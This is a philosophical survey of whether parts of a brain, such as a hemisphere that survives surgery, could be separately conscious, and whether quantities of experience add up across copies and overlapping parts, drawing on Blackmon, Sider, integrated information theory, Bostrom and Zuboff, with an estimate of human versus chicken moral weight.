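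This is trivially true if mental properties are identical to physical properties, and many property dualists and functionalists accept it too. Dualists who believe that an immaterial mind interacts with the brain reject it, as do externalists, who think that experience depends partly on a creature's relations to its environment.

Organizational invariance comes close to implying Blackmon's premise. A system's organization consists of how its components would respond to one another and to possible inputs, and these dispositions seem to be intrinsic. Pelczar argues that a brain could have its dispositions to turn inputs into outputs even if nothing else existed. If that is right, two physically identical things in identical states also share a functional organization, so the principle implies that they have the same experiences. Blackmon's premise doesn't imply organizational invariance, because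 a philosopher who thinks that experience requires living neurons can accept the premise and reject Chalmers's principle.

Blackmon's main argument has four steps:

1. In some cases, there is something it is like to have a hemisphere detached.
2. This detachment experience consists of an experience of interacting with the hemisphere, followed by an experience of not interacting with it.
3. The experience of interacting supervenes on the intrinsic properties of some part of the brain that will survive the operation, which is either the other hemisphere or a part of it.
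4. So the other hemisphere, or a part of it, has experience before the operation as well as after it.

Since a surgeon could have removed either hemisphere, the argument applies to both. Blackmon concludes that a typical brain hosts at least three minds, one for each hemisphere and one for the whole. He gives a parallel argument from the Wada test, where the advantage is that the patient is awake both when one hemisphere goes to sleep and when it wakes up.

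The reasoning also applies to smaller losses. Many people survive a minor stroke, so for every region that a person could lose to a stroke and remain conscious, the rest of the brain is already a conscious mind. Neurons also die throughout life without ending anyone's experience, so the brain without neuron 1 has a mind, the brain without neuron 2 has another, and so on for tens of billions of neurons. Leaving out each possible pair of neurons adds more than 10²¹ minds.

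Thomas Nagel raised this prospect in 1971 as a reason not to say that everyone has two minds. He observed that surgeons could also disconnect vision, hearing and speech from one another within a single hemisphere, which would suggest several minds per hemisphere. "Where is one to stop?" he asked. If the number is largely arbitrary, he thought, there is no point in asking how many minds a brain has.

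Blackmon replies that we don't know how much brain matter, or what structure, is enough for a mind, and that this ignorance isn't new. He expects a limit, and he doesn't think a single neuron has a mind. Unless there is a fact about where the limit lies, his reply doesn't answer the charge that the number is arbitrary. If the boundary of consciousness is vague, as Mogensen thinks it may be, nobody could complete the count even with perfect knowledge of the brain.

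### Testing the third step

Blackmon supports the third step by arguing that nothing can interact with a hemisphere, or be detached from it, if it includes part of that hemisphere. Whatever experiences the interaction must therefore lie wholly outside the hemisphere the surgeon removes.

He compares the detachment experience to losing a wallet, first having it and later not having it. But a wallet was never part of its owner. Losing a hemisphere may be more like losing ten kilograms, where nobody infers that a lighter person was there all along, carrying the extra weight. Similarly, a patient can see both sides of the room before a Wada test and only one side during it. This is a change in one person's experience, which may have depended on the whole brain before the injection.

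The patients' reports support the first step only if "detachment experience" covers ordinary changes of this sort. For the third step, Blackmon needs one hemisphere to have a more specific experience, that of interacting with the other. He accepts that people with two connected hemispheres can't report this experience, and suggests that activity elsewhere in the brain may drown out the report. That could be true, but then the patients' reports don't show that the experience exists.

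Blackmon considers three objections to this step:

- A connected hemisphere isn't a person. He replies that dogs may be conscious without being persons, so a hemisphere could be too. If a hemisphere became a person only on being disconnected, different persons would also come and go during a Wada test.
- There may be a single immaterial mind that interacts with as much of the brain as is working. This rejects his starting premise, and he thinks it ought to be possible to test such a view by looking for physical effects that have no physical cause.
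- The mind may belong to the brainstem, which both hemispheres share and which survives the operation. He replies that no research supports the idea that hemispheres contribute only unconscious processing, and that his argument would then apply to parts of the brainstem.

The third objection is stronger than he allows. The system that keeps talking after a hemispherectomy is a hemisphere together with the thalamus, the brainstem and other lower structures. At most, the argument shows that this larger system was conscious before the surgery. The corresponding systems on the left and right overlap, and neither consists of cortex alone.

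A simpler argument would leave out the experience of interaction. Suppose a surgeon could instantly cut every connection to one hemisphere while the patient was awake. Briefly, until the loss of signals began to affect it, the surviving system would be in the same state as if the cut had not been made. If it was conscious then, Blackmon's premise implies that it would also have been conscious with the connections intact.

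An experience may take longer than this moment lasts, but an engineer could extend the moment by supplying the surviving half with exactly the signals that the lost half would have sent. It is hard to believe that these signals would make the patient unconscious, since patients are conscious without them. The half would then be conscious while in the same states as it would be in an intact brain. I think this version is stronger than Blackmon's, because it relies only on his premise about intrinsic properties and a modest claim about a patient. Someone who denies that the half is also conscious in an intact brain has to explain how being attached to the other half could make a difference.

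### Maximality

In *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle*, Schwitzgebel (2015) gives two ways to deny consciousness to parts of a person. Either the parts lack some structural feature that consciousness requires, or consciousness doesn't nest, so parts of a conscious whole can't be conscious even when they have every such feature. The half of a brain that survives a hemispherectomy evidently has the features, so only a ban on nesting could explain why it wasn't conscious before the surgery.

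Maximality is the claim that a thing is conscious only if it isn't part of a larger conscious thing of the same kind. The philosopher Trenton Merricks thinks that the parts of people aren't conscious, but he doesn't explain this by their surroundings. In *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience* (1998), he imagines a woman who slices off a finger. Immediately afterwards, her remaining atoms make up a conscious person. Immediately before, the same atoms in the same arrangement made up all of her except the finger, a part he calls the finger-complement.

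If consciousness is intrinsic, and an object's intrinsic properties depend only on its atoms and their arrangement, then a person's finger-complement (the whole body except one finger) is conscious too. So are the tooth-complement, the toe-complement and a great many others. Merricks finds it incredible that so many thinkers are sitting in one chair, and concludes that consciousness doesn't depend only on atoms and their arrangement. This implies that two groups of atoms could match perfectly while only one of them made up a conscious being. Organizational invariance would then be false, because the two groups would have the same organization.

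Merricks argues that consciousness is intrinsic because a conscious being could be the only thing in existence, as some theists believe God once was. Hawley (1998) replies that consciousness might still be extrinsic. Atoms might form a conscious being only when suitably isolated, and an object that exists alone is completely isolated.

Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, develops this idea by comparing being conscious with being a house. All of a house except one window isn't a second house, because its border is in the wrong place, but it would have been a house if the window had never existed. Sider thinks "conscious" works the same way. In his example, Martha has all her fingers, and Mary is exactly like her except that she has lost one. All of Martha except that finger is an exact duplicate of Mary. Mary is conscious, but on Sider's view her duplicate isn't,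 because it is part of Martha.

Sider accepts that a copy of this part would be conscious if it existed alone, since it would have a working brain and would not be part of something larger. So he accepts the first premise of the argument for conscious subsystems and rejects the second. He agrees that it would be bizarre if a finger made the difference between a full mental life and none. He therefore introduces a property called consciousness*, which requires everything consciousness does except not being part of something larger. Martha and the large part of her both have it. On this account, people use the stricter word because it makes counting easier, just as it is easier to count one cat than thousands of overlapping cats.

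Merricks (2003) replies in *Maximality and Consciousness* that Martha still shares her chair with countless beings that have her full mental life, and that Sider has only stopped calling them conscious. By Sider's own account, being conscious feels no different from being conscious*. No one could then tell by introspection that they are conscious, since a merely conscious* being would reach the same conclusion about itself. Merricks adds that if these beings are real, a haircut would end some of them but not others, and so would seem to be murder.

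Sider thinks the multitude is harmless because its members overlap almost completely. They share a brain and think the same thoughts, so they don't crowd one another out or have objectionably separate experiences. This is a reasonable response to the case of brains that lack one neuron. Those brains may just be different ways of drawing a boundary around a single stream of experience, in which case Blackmon's billions of minds are much less surprising than they sound.

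The response works less well for a hemisphere. Half a brain contains only part of the information in the whole, so its experiences, if it has any, presumably differ from the person's. Sider's rule also concerns *large* parts, and a small colour area isn't a large part of a brain. In any case, his rule can't show that an embedded part feels nothing. If an isolated copy of a region is conscious, then on Sider's view the original region is at least conscious*, and if the copy feels pain, the original feels something that differs from pain only in name. Organizational invariance would remain almost unchanged as a principle about consciousness*.

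### Bans on nested minds

Other philosophers have proposed that one conscious being can't contain another. In 1967, Hilary Putnam suggested that nothing that can feel pain can be divided into parts that can each feel pain. He wanted to keep functionalism from implying that a swarm of bees is a single creature in pain.

Putnam's rule prevents a whole and its parts from both feeling pain, but it doesn't determine which of them does. In the case of a bee swarm, the bees feel pain and the swarm doesn't. A defender of the rule wants the opposite result for a brain, so that the person feels pain and the hemispheres don't. That requires a further principle that favours the person over the hemispheres.

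Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, rejects such bans. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, reports that Schwitzgebel finds them arbitrary and uses two stories against them. In one, aliens that behave much like humans have millions of interacting insects in their heads instead of neurons. If the insects are conscious, a ban implies that the aliens aren't. In the other, which Block invented, a tiny conscious organism enters someone's brain and takes over the work of a neuron. The person behaves as before, but Putnam's rule implies that the organism has ended their consciousness.

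A defender could reverse the second verdict and hold that the organism loses its consciousness when it joins the brain. Someone who wants to hold that hemispheres are unconscious would need this view, but it is just as odd. The organism would lose consciousness even if its senses and nervous system were intact and it was doing exactly what it would do outside the brain.

Pelczar offers a larger version of this case. In it, the sense organs of a body like the actor Jackie Chan's send their signals to a device, which feeds a different set of signals to somebody else's brain. That brain's outputs go to another device, which controls the body. Together, the two devices respond to the body's signals just as the input and output surfaces of Chan's brain would. Pelczar, who thinks that a brain's mental life depends only on how its outputs depend on its inputs, concludes that there are two agents.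 One has Chan's mind, and the other is the person whose brain serves as Chan's internal wiring. This second agent is permanently deceived about where they are and what they are doing, but still thinks. Under a strict ban, one of the two would have to be unconscious. If it were the second, an ordinary human brain would lose all its experience because of what it was plugged into.

Kammerer defends a narrower ban that avoids the counterexamples about insects and tiny organisms. On his principle, a whole lacks a conscious state that its organization would normally produce if two conditions hold. First, some part plays a role that requires it to have conscious mental states about the whole. Second, if no part played such a role, the whole would no longer have the organization that is sufficient for the state. The United States meets both conditions, because its citizens have thoughts about their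 country and it couldn't function without those thoughts. The aliens don't, because their insects know nothing of the creature they make up, and neurons could play the same role.

This principle can't be used to deny that parts of the brain are conscious, because when it applies, it rules out experience only in the whole. It also doesn't seem to apply to brains, since no region needs conscious thoughts about the person to function.

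Schwitzgebel's reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016), raises a difficulty that any ban on nesting could face. It describes Leo, who belongs to a conscious group and manages the video feeds that let it see part of the Tonga Trench. On Monday, Leo knows nothing of the group, and the group sees the trench. On Wednesday, he is depressed and keeps working only because he knows the group relies on him. His conscious thought about the group is now arguably required for his work, so Kammerer's principle implies that the group can no longer see the trench. On Thursday, he feels better and the group can see the trench again, although its processing has been the same throughout.

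Schwitzgebel argues that a stricter version of the principle might never apply to anything. He expects some version of the flickering experience to affect any theory that allows consciousness to come and go while the organization at that level stays the same.

Suppose that belonging to a conscious person ends a circuit's own experience. Each flip of Chalmers's switch between two isomorphic circuits would then end the experience of the circuit that joins the brain and begin that of the circuit that leaves it, even though both go through the same states throughout. This contradicts organizational invariance as applied to parts, although a small circuit would have no mistaken beliefs about what was happening to it.

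### The exclusion postulate

Integrated information theory, the work of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues, includes a ban on nesting that does determine which system keeps its experience. The theory measures how far a system's parts constrain one another's past and future states beyond what the parts would do separately. This quantity is called integrated information, or Φ. The exclusion postulate then selects one system from any group of overlapping candidates. In outline, it works as follows:

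1. Take every set of units in the brain as a candidate, from small clusters to the whole, and treat everything outside the candidate as fixed background.
2. Find the way of cutting the candidate into parts that makes the least difference to its causal structure. The difference that this cut makes is the candidate's Φ. A system that falls into two independent halves has a Φ of 0.
3. Compare candidates that share any units. Only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, and the smaller and larger systems that overlap with it have no experience.

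The theory selects the scale of the units and the length of the time step in the same way. Systems that share no units don't compete, so two people in a room can both be conscious.

Suppose, to simplify, that a brain consists of two hemispheres with no shared structures, and that the whole has a Φ of 50, the left hemisphere 30 and the right 25. Because the whole has the highest Φ, neither hemisphere has any experience of its own. If a surgeon then cuts the fibres between them one at a time, the Φ of the whole gradually falls while that of each hemisphere hardly changes. When the Φ of the whole drops below 30, the whole stops being conscious and the left hemisphere becomes conscious. The right hemisphere becomes conscious too, because it doesn't overlap with the left.

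Integrated information theory gives a more definite result than Sider's view. Sider holds that an embedded part has everything that matters except the name, whereas integrated information theory holds that it has no experience and uses a quantity to explain why. Tononi and his colleagues defend the rule that excludes embedded parts partly by arguing that an experience is definite, with the contents it has and no others, and that a theory shouldn't posit more causes than necessary.

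The theory gives definite answers, but it implies that cutting a single fibre in the example replaces one mind with two, although almost nothing in either hemisphere has changed. Chalmers objected to this kind of discontinuity in the case of replaced neurons. The theory also makes the consciousness of a part depend on a comparison with other systems, so Blackmon's premise about intrinsic properties is false if the theory is true. Nobody can carry out the comparison for a real brain, because there are too many candidate sets. A system of three units has 7, and one of 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

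An exact physical copy of the left hemisphere, running alone and receiving the same signals, would still have a Φ of 30. Under the postulate, the copy would be conscious, but the original inside the intact brain would not. Evidence that a copied fragment had experiences would therefore not show whether the region it was copied from has them. Tononi's group also rejects organizational invariance for some whole systems. On their theory, an ordinary digital computer could run a perfect simulation of a brain and have almost no integrated information, because integrated information depends on the hardware's causal structure.

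### The functionalist reply

Fischer and colleagues mainly dispute the argument's first premise, that some subsystems would be conscious in isolation. One of their objections is to the theories people use to support it. Many scientists who study consciousness are looking for neural correlates, conditions that reliably accompany people's reports of experience. A finding that recurrent processing accompanies such reports in humans doesn't imply that everything with recurrent processing is conscious. If it did, electrons might be conscious, since each influences other particles that influence it in return. Some theorists do intend their theories as accounts of what consciousness is, but Fischer and colleagues give these much less credence because they go far beyond the evidence about reports.

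Their other objection is based on functionalism, which in its standard versions holds that a state is conscious because of its relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. A large number of neurons doesn't guarantee those relations. A fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons, and a human brain has enough for hundreds of thousands of groups of that size. But the fly's brain evolved to turn what the fly senses into behaviour that keeps it alive, whereas a group of cortical neurons evolved to contribute a little to a person's behaviour. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the group's activity also had the pattern that gives a fly its experiences.

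Fischer and colleagues add that the extra neurons in a large brain are more likely to allow finer discrimination, more categories or the combination of more inputs than to repeat the same function thousands of times. Some functions that could be necessary for consciousness, such as selective attention, also seem to bring together activity from across the whole brain, and are unlikely to occur in every small part of it.

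The same reasoning counts against consciousness in an isolated copy. Activity in the original colour area has the relations that functionalists look for, since it helps a person recognize ripe fruit and talk about it, but these relations make it part of the person's experience and don't give the area an experience of its own. A copy on a bench lacks even these relations, because it doesn't guide any behaviour and has no memories, beliefs or desires to interact with. Supplying it with recorded signals wouldn't help much, because a recording doesn't respond to anything the copy does.

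If an engineer connected the copy to a camera, a memory and a motor, the assembled system might have some of the right relations. That system, not the copied area, would then be the candidate for consciousness. Since the original area was never attached to those devices, organizational invariance wouldn't let us infer anything about the area from the assembled system.

Unlike maximality and the exclusion postulate, this reply treats a part and its exact copy alike. On this view, neither has an experience of its own, so a functionalist can apply organizational invariance to both without contradiction. For small regions, I find this the most convincing reply to the argument, because it doesn't require a region to lose its experience merely by being attached to something.

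The argument that a part of a brain lacks the relations functionalism requires for consciousness is much weaker for half a brain. The system that remains after a hemispherectomy perceives, remembers, plans and often speaks, so it clearly has those relations. It had most of them before the operation too, when it received signals from the senses and controlled one side of the body. A functionalist could answer that its states were then also available to the other half, and so belonged to a single larger mind. But this shows only that there was a larger mind. To rule out a smaller one inside it, the functionalist would have to add a rule against nesting, and such rules have their own problems.

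## Do experiences add up across parts and copies?

If the half of a brain that survives a hemispherectomy was already conscious before the operation, the patient's head may have contained more than one stream of experience. That wouldn't necessarily mean it contained more experience, because the streams might have shared their contents. Similarly, running a thousand copies of a conscious circuit might produce a thousand times as much experience as running one, or the same amount.

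Organizational invariance implies that functional isomorphs have experiences that feel exactly alike, but it doesn't settle whether each has its own experience or all of them share one.

### Three kinds of sum

Let Q(X) be the quantity of experience in a system X over some fixed period, where one stream of ordinary waking experience counts as 1. Additivity can then mean three things:

- Separate whole copies: if n exact copies of X run apart from one another in the same states, Q(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = n × Q(X). This fails if copies in identical states share a single experience, because the total is then Q(X) however many there are.
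- Disconnected parts: if no signals pass between the parts P₁, …, Pₖ, then Q(P₁ + … + Pₖ) = Q(P₁) + … + Q(Pₖ). This fails if a collection can have an experience although its members don't affect one another, or if two parts with identical experiences share them.
- Connected or overlapping parts: if P₁, …, Pₖ make up one working system S, then Q(S) = Q(P₁) + … + Q(Pₖ). This fails if S has experiences that none of its parts has, if the parts lose their experiences when they join S, or if the sum counts the same experience more than once.

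Adding up the amounts of experience in different parts requires a common unit. Two copies of one brain have the same experience twice, so we can count instances. But a brain's colour area and a whole person would have very different experiences, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. If one copy of a circuit has no experience, adding up a thousand copies still gives none.

### Two brains in the same state

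Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or produce a single one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He sets aside whether there would be one person or two.

Bostrom's ethical argument starts with someone deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so the suffering is no reason not to make it. Torture would likewise add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed somewhere. Bostrom finds this very implausible. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody could cause a new pain or pleasure.

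Some difficulties with an infinite universe remain even if Duplication is true. If there are already infinitely many pains, one more leaves the total infinite, so we can't use totals to distinguish a world with an extra pain from one without it. But on Duplication, a torturer still causes a pain that would not otherwise have existed.

Bostrom's other main argument concerns evidence. Astronomers find that the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In a universe that contains every possible human experience, some observers will wrongly get a reading of 3.1. Suppose ten in every million observers get the wrong reading, whichever of the two temperatures is the true one. A reading of 2.7 is then 99,999 times as likely if the true temperature is 2.7 as if it is 3.1, so it is excellent evidence for 2.7.

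Under Unification, though, observers with exactly the same experience share a single instance of it. Whatever the true temperature is, there is one instance of each possible experience of reading 2.7 and one of each possible experience of reading 3.1, so a reading would be no evidence about the temperature. Having more possible experiences of one reading than of the other wouldn't help, because that difference would be the same at either temperature.

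Bostrom also points out that under Unification, whether a brain produces experience depends on what happens in remote galaxies. A brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

These arguments show that Unification has unwelcome consequences, but they don't prove it false. Someone could accept Unification and hold that ethics and evidence depend on the number of brains, not the number of experiences. Bostrom thinks any such view would be less natural. He is probably right, since it is hard to see why an extra brain in pain would matter if it added no pain.

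### Zuboff's single experience

Bostrom found only one defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who wrote the story about scattered neurons. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines a scientist who puts a person's brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other, and gives both the same stimulation. The scientist swaps a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other. The person presumably stays where they were, since they have only received some identical tissue. The same seems true of the next three swaps. Yet the scientist could have reached the same final arrangement by exchanging the two whole brains, and then people would say that the two subjects had changed places. Zuboff thinks the difference in history is too slight to explain such different results. He concludes that there was only one subject from the start, having one experience in both brains.

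He compares an experience to a novel. Two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* in a shop contain only one novel and one Huck, and swapping the first halves of the copies does not affect Huck.

Bostrom replies that on Duplication there are two streams of experience throughout, one for each lump of brain matter, and it doesn't matter whether we say the brains have changed places. The comparison with a novel also assumes what Zuboff needs to show. An experience is something that happens, so it may be more like a performance than a text. If two theatres put on the same play on the same night, there is one play but two performances.

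Zuboff's other argument is about probability. On the usual view, a person exists only because one particular sperm cell reached the egg at their conception, and the same is true of each of their ancestors, so their existence is extremely unlikely. Zuboff thinks no luck was needed, because any conscious being would have been the same person. He compares this to finding a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely if every coin has two heads as it is if the coins are fair. According to Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*, he argues that all empirical discovery relies on this kind of inference.

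The argument requires people to reason from their own existence. If the evidence is only that somebody exists, the usual view predicts it. Zuboff accepts that a person's existence is remarkable only from that person's perspective, but he thinks this is enough. A critic would reject that step. His conclusion that all conscious beings are one person is also about who has the experiences, not how much experience there is. Even if it were true, beings with different experiences could still have more experience in total than one of them has.

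### Splitting a computer in two

Assuming Duplication, Bostrom asks when the new experience appears in a gradual process of copying. To make the question precise, he supposes that a powerful enough digital computer running the right program would be conscious. He imagines a computer made of copper wires, with a program that simulates both a mind and its surroundings. An engineer turns it into two computers. The steps for one wire are as follows, and the engineer does something similar to every memory register and logic gate:

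1. Signals travel along the wire as usual.
2. The engineer imagines a plane running along the length of the wire and dividing it into an upper and a lower half. No current crosses the plane.
3. The engineer inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. The engineer cuts through the insulation, moves the halves far apart, and adjusts the power supply so that each computer has the original current and voltage.

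There is one stream of experience at the beginning and two at the end. Imagining a plane can't change anything, and the final step only moves apart two computers that already work independently. So Bostrom concludes that the second stream appears when the engineer inserts the insulation.

The insulation removes a counterfactual dependence between the two halves of each wire. Without the insulation, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have gone through the lower half instead. Once the insulation is in place, a blockage in the upper half affects only the upper computer, and the two computers could process different inputs. In Chalmers's terms, the upper halves didn't originally form an automaton of their own, because their next state could depend on the lower halves. Klein's account of computation uses dispositions instead of counterfactuals. Bostrom thinks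 it gives the same result, because the two halves of a wire have no separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal until something insulates them from each other.

Bostrom's answer conflicts with Maudlin's claim that experience depends only on physical activity at the time. No current crosses the plane before or after the engineer inserts the sheet, so the inert sheet would double the number of experiences without changing the signals. Someone who accepts Maudlin's claim might reply that the thick wires carried two streams all along. But the engineer could have imagined any number of planes, so it would be hard to justify counting only two. A computationalist who already thinks that unused possibilities matter to consciousness can accept Bostrom's answer more easily.

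### Duplicating a growing part

Bostrom then considers computers that are only partly split. Suppose an engineer duplicates every gate and wire, but lets the two parallel outputs merge before they reach the next gate. Bostrom thinks the experience has not doubled, because the copies run independently for only one gate at a time, and a single gate does too little to support an experience. The engineer then extends one of the parallel stretches over two gates, then many, until it covers most of the circuit and stays separate for many clock cycles.

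Under Bostrom's rule, a parallel segment duplicates an experience only if the segment would have generated it alone. If the original system S gains a parallel segment D, the total amount of experience is Q(S) + Q(D), where Q(D) is the amount D would generate alone. Once D covers the whole computer, the entire stream of experience exists twice. Until then, only fragments of the stream exist twice, but each of those fragments is duplicated completely.

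This rule applies directly to a copy of part of a brain. Suppose a surgeon installs a second colour area beside the original and feeds it the same signals, as in Chalmers's backup circuit example. If Zeki and Bartels are right that activity in such an area is enough for an experience of colour, two colour experiences now occur in the patient's head. If a holist is right, the new area adds no experience. The number of duplicated neurons doesn't settle how many experiences there are, because the duplicates might form one long independent stretch or merge with the originals at every step.

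### Leaky insulation and fractions of an experience

In another version of the case, the engineer puts insulation throughout the computer at once, but the insulation leaks. Bostrom models the leak as a device at each point that lets signals cross with probability P. The insulation has no effect if P is 1 and is perfect if P is 0. If each device is fixed as open or closed before the program starts, some components are insulated and others aren't, so Bostrom's rule for parallel segments applies.

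The case is more puzzling if the devices keep changing at random and P is high, but by an extraordinary coincidence no device lets a signal cross during the whole run. The halves then behave just like two separate computers. Bostrom suggests that a system must be reliable to some extent to run a program at all, and reliability comes in degrees. So the number of experiences might be between one and two, and he asks whether it could be something like 1.78.

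The same puzzle can arise without any copying. Take a computer made of unreliable AND gates, which should output 1 only if both their inputs are 1, and suppose that it happens to get through a run without a mistake. Bostrom describes three ways this could happen:

- Each gate has a reliable core that a chance device sometimes disables, but no device does so on this run. The computer runs the program.
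- Some devices do disable their cores, and the random outputs that replace them happen to be correct. The computer only mimics the program.
- The gates have no reliable cores, and each simply has a 0.99 probability of giving the right output.

With gates of this last kind, a run of 1,000 operations would be free of mistakes only about four times in 100,000. It isn't obvious whether such a run would produce the experience. Bostrom imagines a series of computers whose gates range from perfectly reliable to completely random. The first computer has the experience and the last doesn't. Because all the gates become unreliable together, the experience can't lose its contents one at a time along the series. Bostrom thinks it would be arbitrary for the whole experience to stop at some exact probability. He suggests that the same experience exists in smaller and smaller quantities, so that a computer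 in the middle might have 0.85 of it.

Quantity in this sense differs from degree of consciousness. A lower degree of consciousness might make someone's experiences fainter or more fragmentary, which would affect what their life was like. But if the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, the pain feels exactly the same. In Bostrom's view, there is less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person has a pain than when two people do.

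He warns against using infants, animals or people falling asleep as examples, because what their experience is like changes too. The same caution applies to partial duplicates. If a copy of half a brain is conscious at all, its experience probably lacks some of the original's contents, and calling it half a unit of experience would confuse missing contents with a smaller quantity.

Bostrom accepts that one could instead say it is indeterminate whether an unreliable computer runs the program. He replies that counting fractions of an experience could make the ordinary concept of a mind more precise and let people state truths it can't express. But his view is awkward to apply to brains, because synapses often fail to pass on a signal. Either an ordinary person has less than one unit of experience, and a less noisy silicon copy would have more, or the noise is part of the program the brain runs.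 Chalmers's principle doesn't resolve this, because it requires a system's states to cause one another reliably.

### Fractions and neural replacement

Bostrom also uses fractional quantities of experience to question the Fading Qualia argument. Chalmers assumed that if Joe's experience fades as chips replace his neurons, his bright red must become something like tepid pink, so Joe is badly wrong about what he is experiencing. John Searle imagined a patient who goes blind during such a replacement and hears his own voice say, against his will, that he sees a red object. In both stories, the quality of the experience changes. Bostrom points out that the quantity could fall instead while the red stayed just as bright, so Joe would still be right about what he was experiencing.

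Bostrom's view resembles Mogensen's reply, in which Joe's experience also stays vivid. But Mogensen holds that there is no fact of the matter about whether Joe has the experience, while Bostrom holds that there is a definite fraction of it.

Bostrom presents this as an objection to one argument for organizational invariance and thinks the principle may be plausible for other reasons. His examples don't show that replacing neurons would reduce the quantity of experience. In those examples, the quantity changes because components become less reliable or less independent of one another, which are changes in organization. Gradually replacing neurons with silicon keeps the organization the same, so a critic of Chalmers would still have to explain why silicon would change the quantity.

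### Parts that no longer exchange signals

Different parts of a brain would presumably have different experiences, if they had any, so Unification gives no reason to doubt that the amounts in two disconnected parts add up. But their sum need not equal the total before the cut. If a surgeon divided a brain into a hundred isolated areas, a holist would expect the total to fall from 1 to 0. If the surgeon instead separated the hemispheres completely and somehow kept both awake, the total might rise from 1 to 2.

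If Zuboff's scattered neurons kept their owner's experience, they would be a counterexample, because their total would be 1 although a single neuron presumably has no experience by itself. But the scattered neurons no longer have the brain's organization, so the principle gives no reason to think that the experience survives.

The hemispheres of a split-brain patient are only partly disconnected. Zuboff quotes a description of experiments in which researchers flashed a word such as "spoon" on the left side of a patient's visual field, so that it reached only the right hemisphere. The patient said they had seen nothing, then used their left hand to find the named object among several that were out of sight.

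Zuboff adapts a story by Derek Parfit in which someone can briefly disconnect their hemispheres by pressing a button. The person sends a concert they have long wanted to hear to one hemisphere and dull coursework to the other. Zuboff thinks one person would both enjoy the concert and suffer through the coursework, although nobody would experience the two together.

In *Counting subjects*, Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) discuss how one might tell whether such a patient is one subject or two. Like Blackmon, they infer from people who have lost a hemisphere that each half of the patient, together with whatever the halves share, is enough for conscious experience. Elizabeth Schechter has pointed out that it doesn't follow that there are two subjects, because two working hemispheres might interact closely enough to support only one. There are two only if some of the patient's experiences are not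 unified, meaning that there is nothing it is like to have them together.

Even if each half would have a Q of 1 by itself, the connected brain might not have a Q of 2. Investigators would also need to know how the halves affect each other.

### Parts that overlap

Counting experiences is much harder when the parts share tissue. Suppose a brain has 100 modules and could lose any one or two of them and remain conscious. If every part that would be conscious alone is also conscious inside the whole, the conscious systems include the whole brain, 100 systems that each lack one module, and 4,950 that each lack two. If the experiences of these 5,051 systems added up, a person with a headache would have 5,051 headaches.

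The number of candidates also depends on how finely we divide the brain. Suppose we split each module into two, making 200, and any four can be removed without ending consciousness. The permitted loss is still 2 per cent of the brain, but there are now more than 66 million candidates.

| Modules | Number the brain can lose | Overlapping conscious systems | Most that could exist without overlapping |
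|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Up to 2 | 5,051 | 1 |
| 100 | Up to 3 | 166,751 | 1 |
| 200 | Up to 4 | 66,018,451 | 1 |

Nothing in the brain changes when the anatomist draws new lines, so these totals can't measure how much experience it contains. One remedy is to subtract whatever two parts share, as we do when we work out the area that two overlapping carpets cover:

Q(A and B together) = Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(the overlap)

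Let A be the brain without its first module and B the brain without its second. Their overlap, which lacks both modules, would also be conscious. Adding A and B and subtracting the overlap gives a total of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which fits Sider's view that such systems share their thoughts. But the left and right hemisphere systems share only the brainstem and other lower structures. If these have no experience of their own, the total is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. By this formula, an intact brain would be equivalent to two people, unless the halves share their experiences or, as integrated information theory implies, lose them when they are part of the whole.

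### People and chickens

Fischer and colleagues, writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities, calculate what hidden subjects would imply for donors who are choosing between helping people and helping animals. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million. If there were one conscious subject for every 220 million neurons, a human brain would contain roughly 400 and a chicken's brain 1. Fischer and colleagues give a probability of 0.2 to each of the two premises from which the existence of conscious subsystems follows, and assume that otherwise there is one subject per brain. The expected number of subjects in a human brain is

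0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) × 1 = 16.96,

or about 17 times the chicken's number. With subsystems of 10,000 neurons, which is more than some insects have, and another probability of 0.2 that systems of that size are conscious, the expected numbers are 68,801 for a person and 177 for a chicken.

In a footnote, they assume that the subsystems don't overlap. Without this assumption, the result would depend on how somebody chose to divide the brain, and even a tiny probability of billions of subjects would outweigh everything else in the calculation. Drawing moral conclusions from the result also requires that experiences add up across connected parts. Somebody who gave that a probability of only 0.1, and otherwise counted one subject, would get 2.6 instead of 17.

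The calculation shows what follows from certain assumptions, and Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on it. They point out that subsystems might have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Even if the experiences were pleasant or unpleasant, they might be unrelated to what the person reports, in which case nobody could tell whether helping the person also helped the subsystems.

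Their second reason is that chickens would have conscious subsystems too, so the ratio between humans and chickens stays below 400. Some cost-effectiveness estimates, which they cite without endorsing, treat a year of a chicken's life as equal to a year of a person's. On those estimates, campaigns to improve how companies treat chickens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Even if that figure were ten times too high, the campaigns would still do more good per dollar after adjusting for a ratio below 400.

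Theories that imply subsystems are conscious also tend to imply that very small animals are conscious. The 1.5 to 2.5 million mites on an average human body together have about 1 per cent as many neurons as a human brain, and there are about 20 quadrillion ants. Donors who took the consciousness of subsystems seriously might therefore have to give priority to invertebrates.

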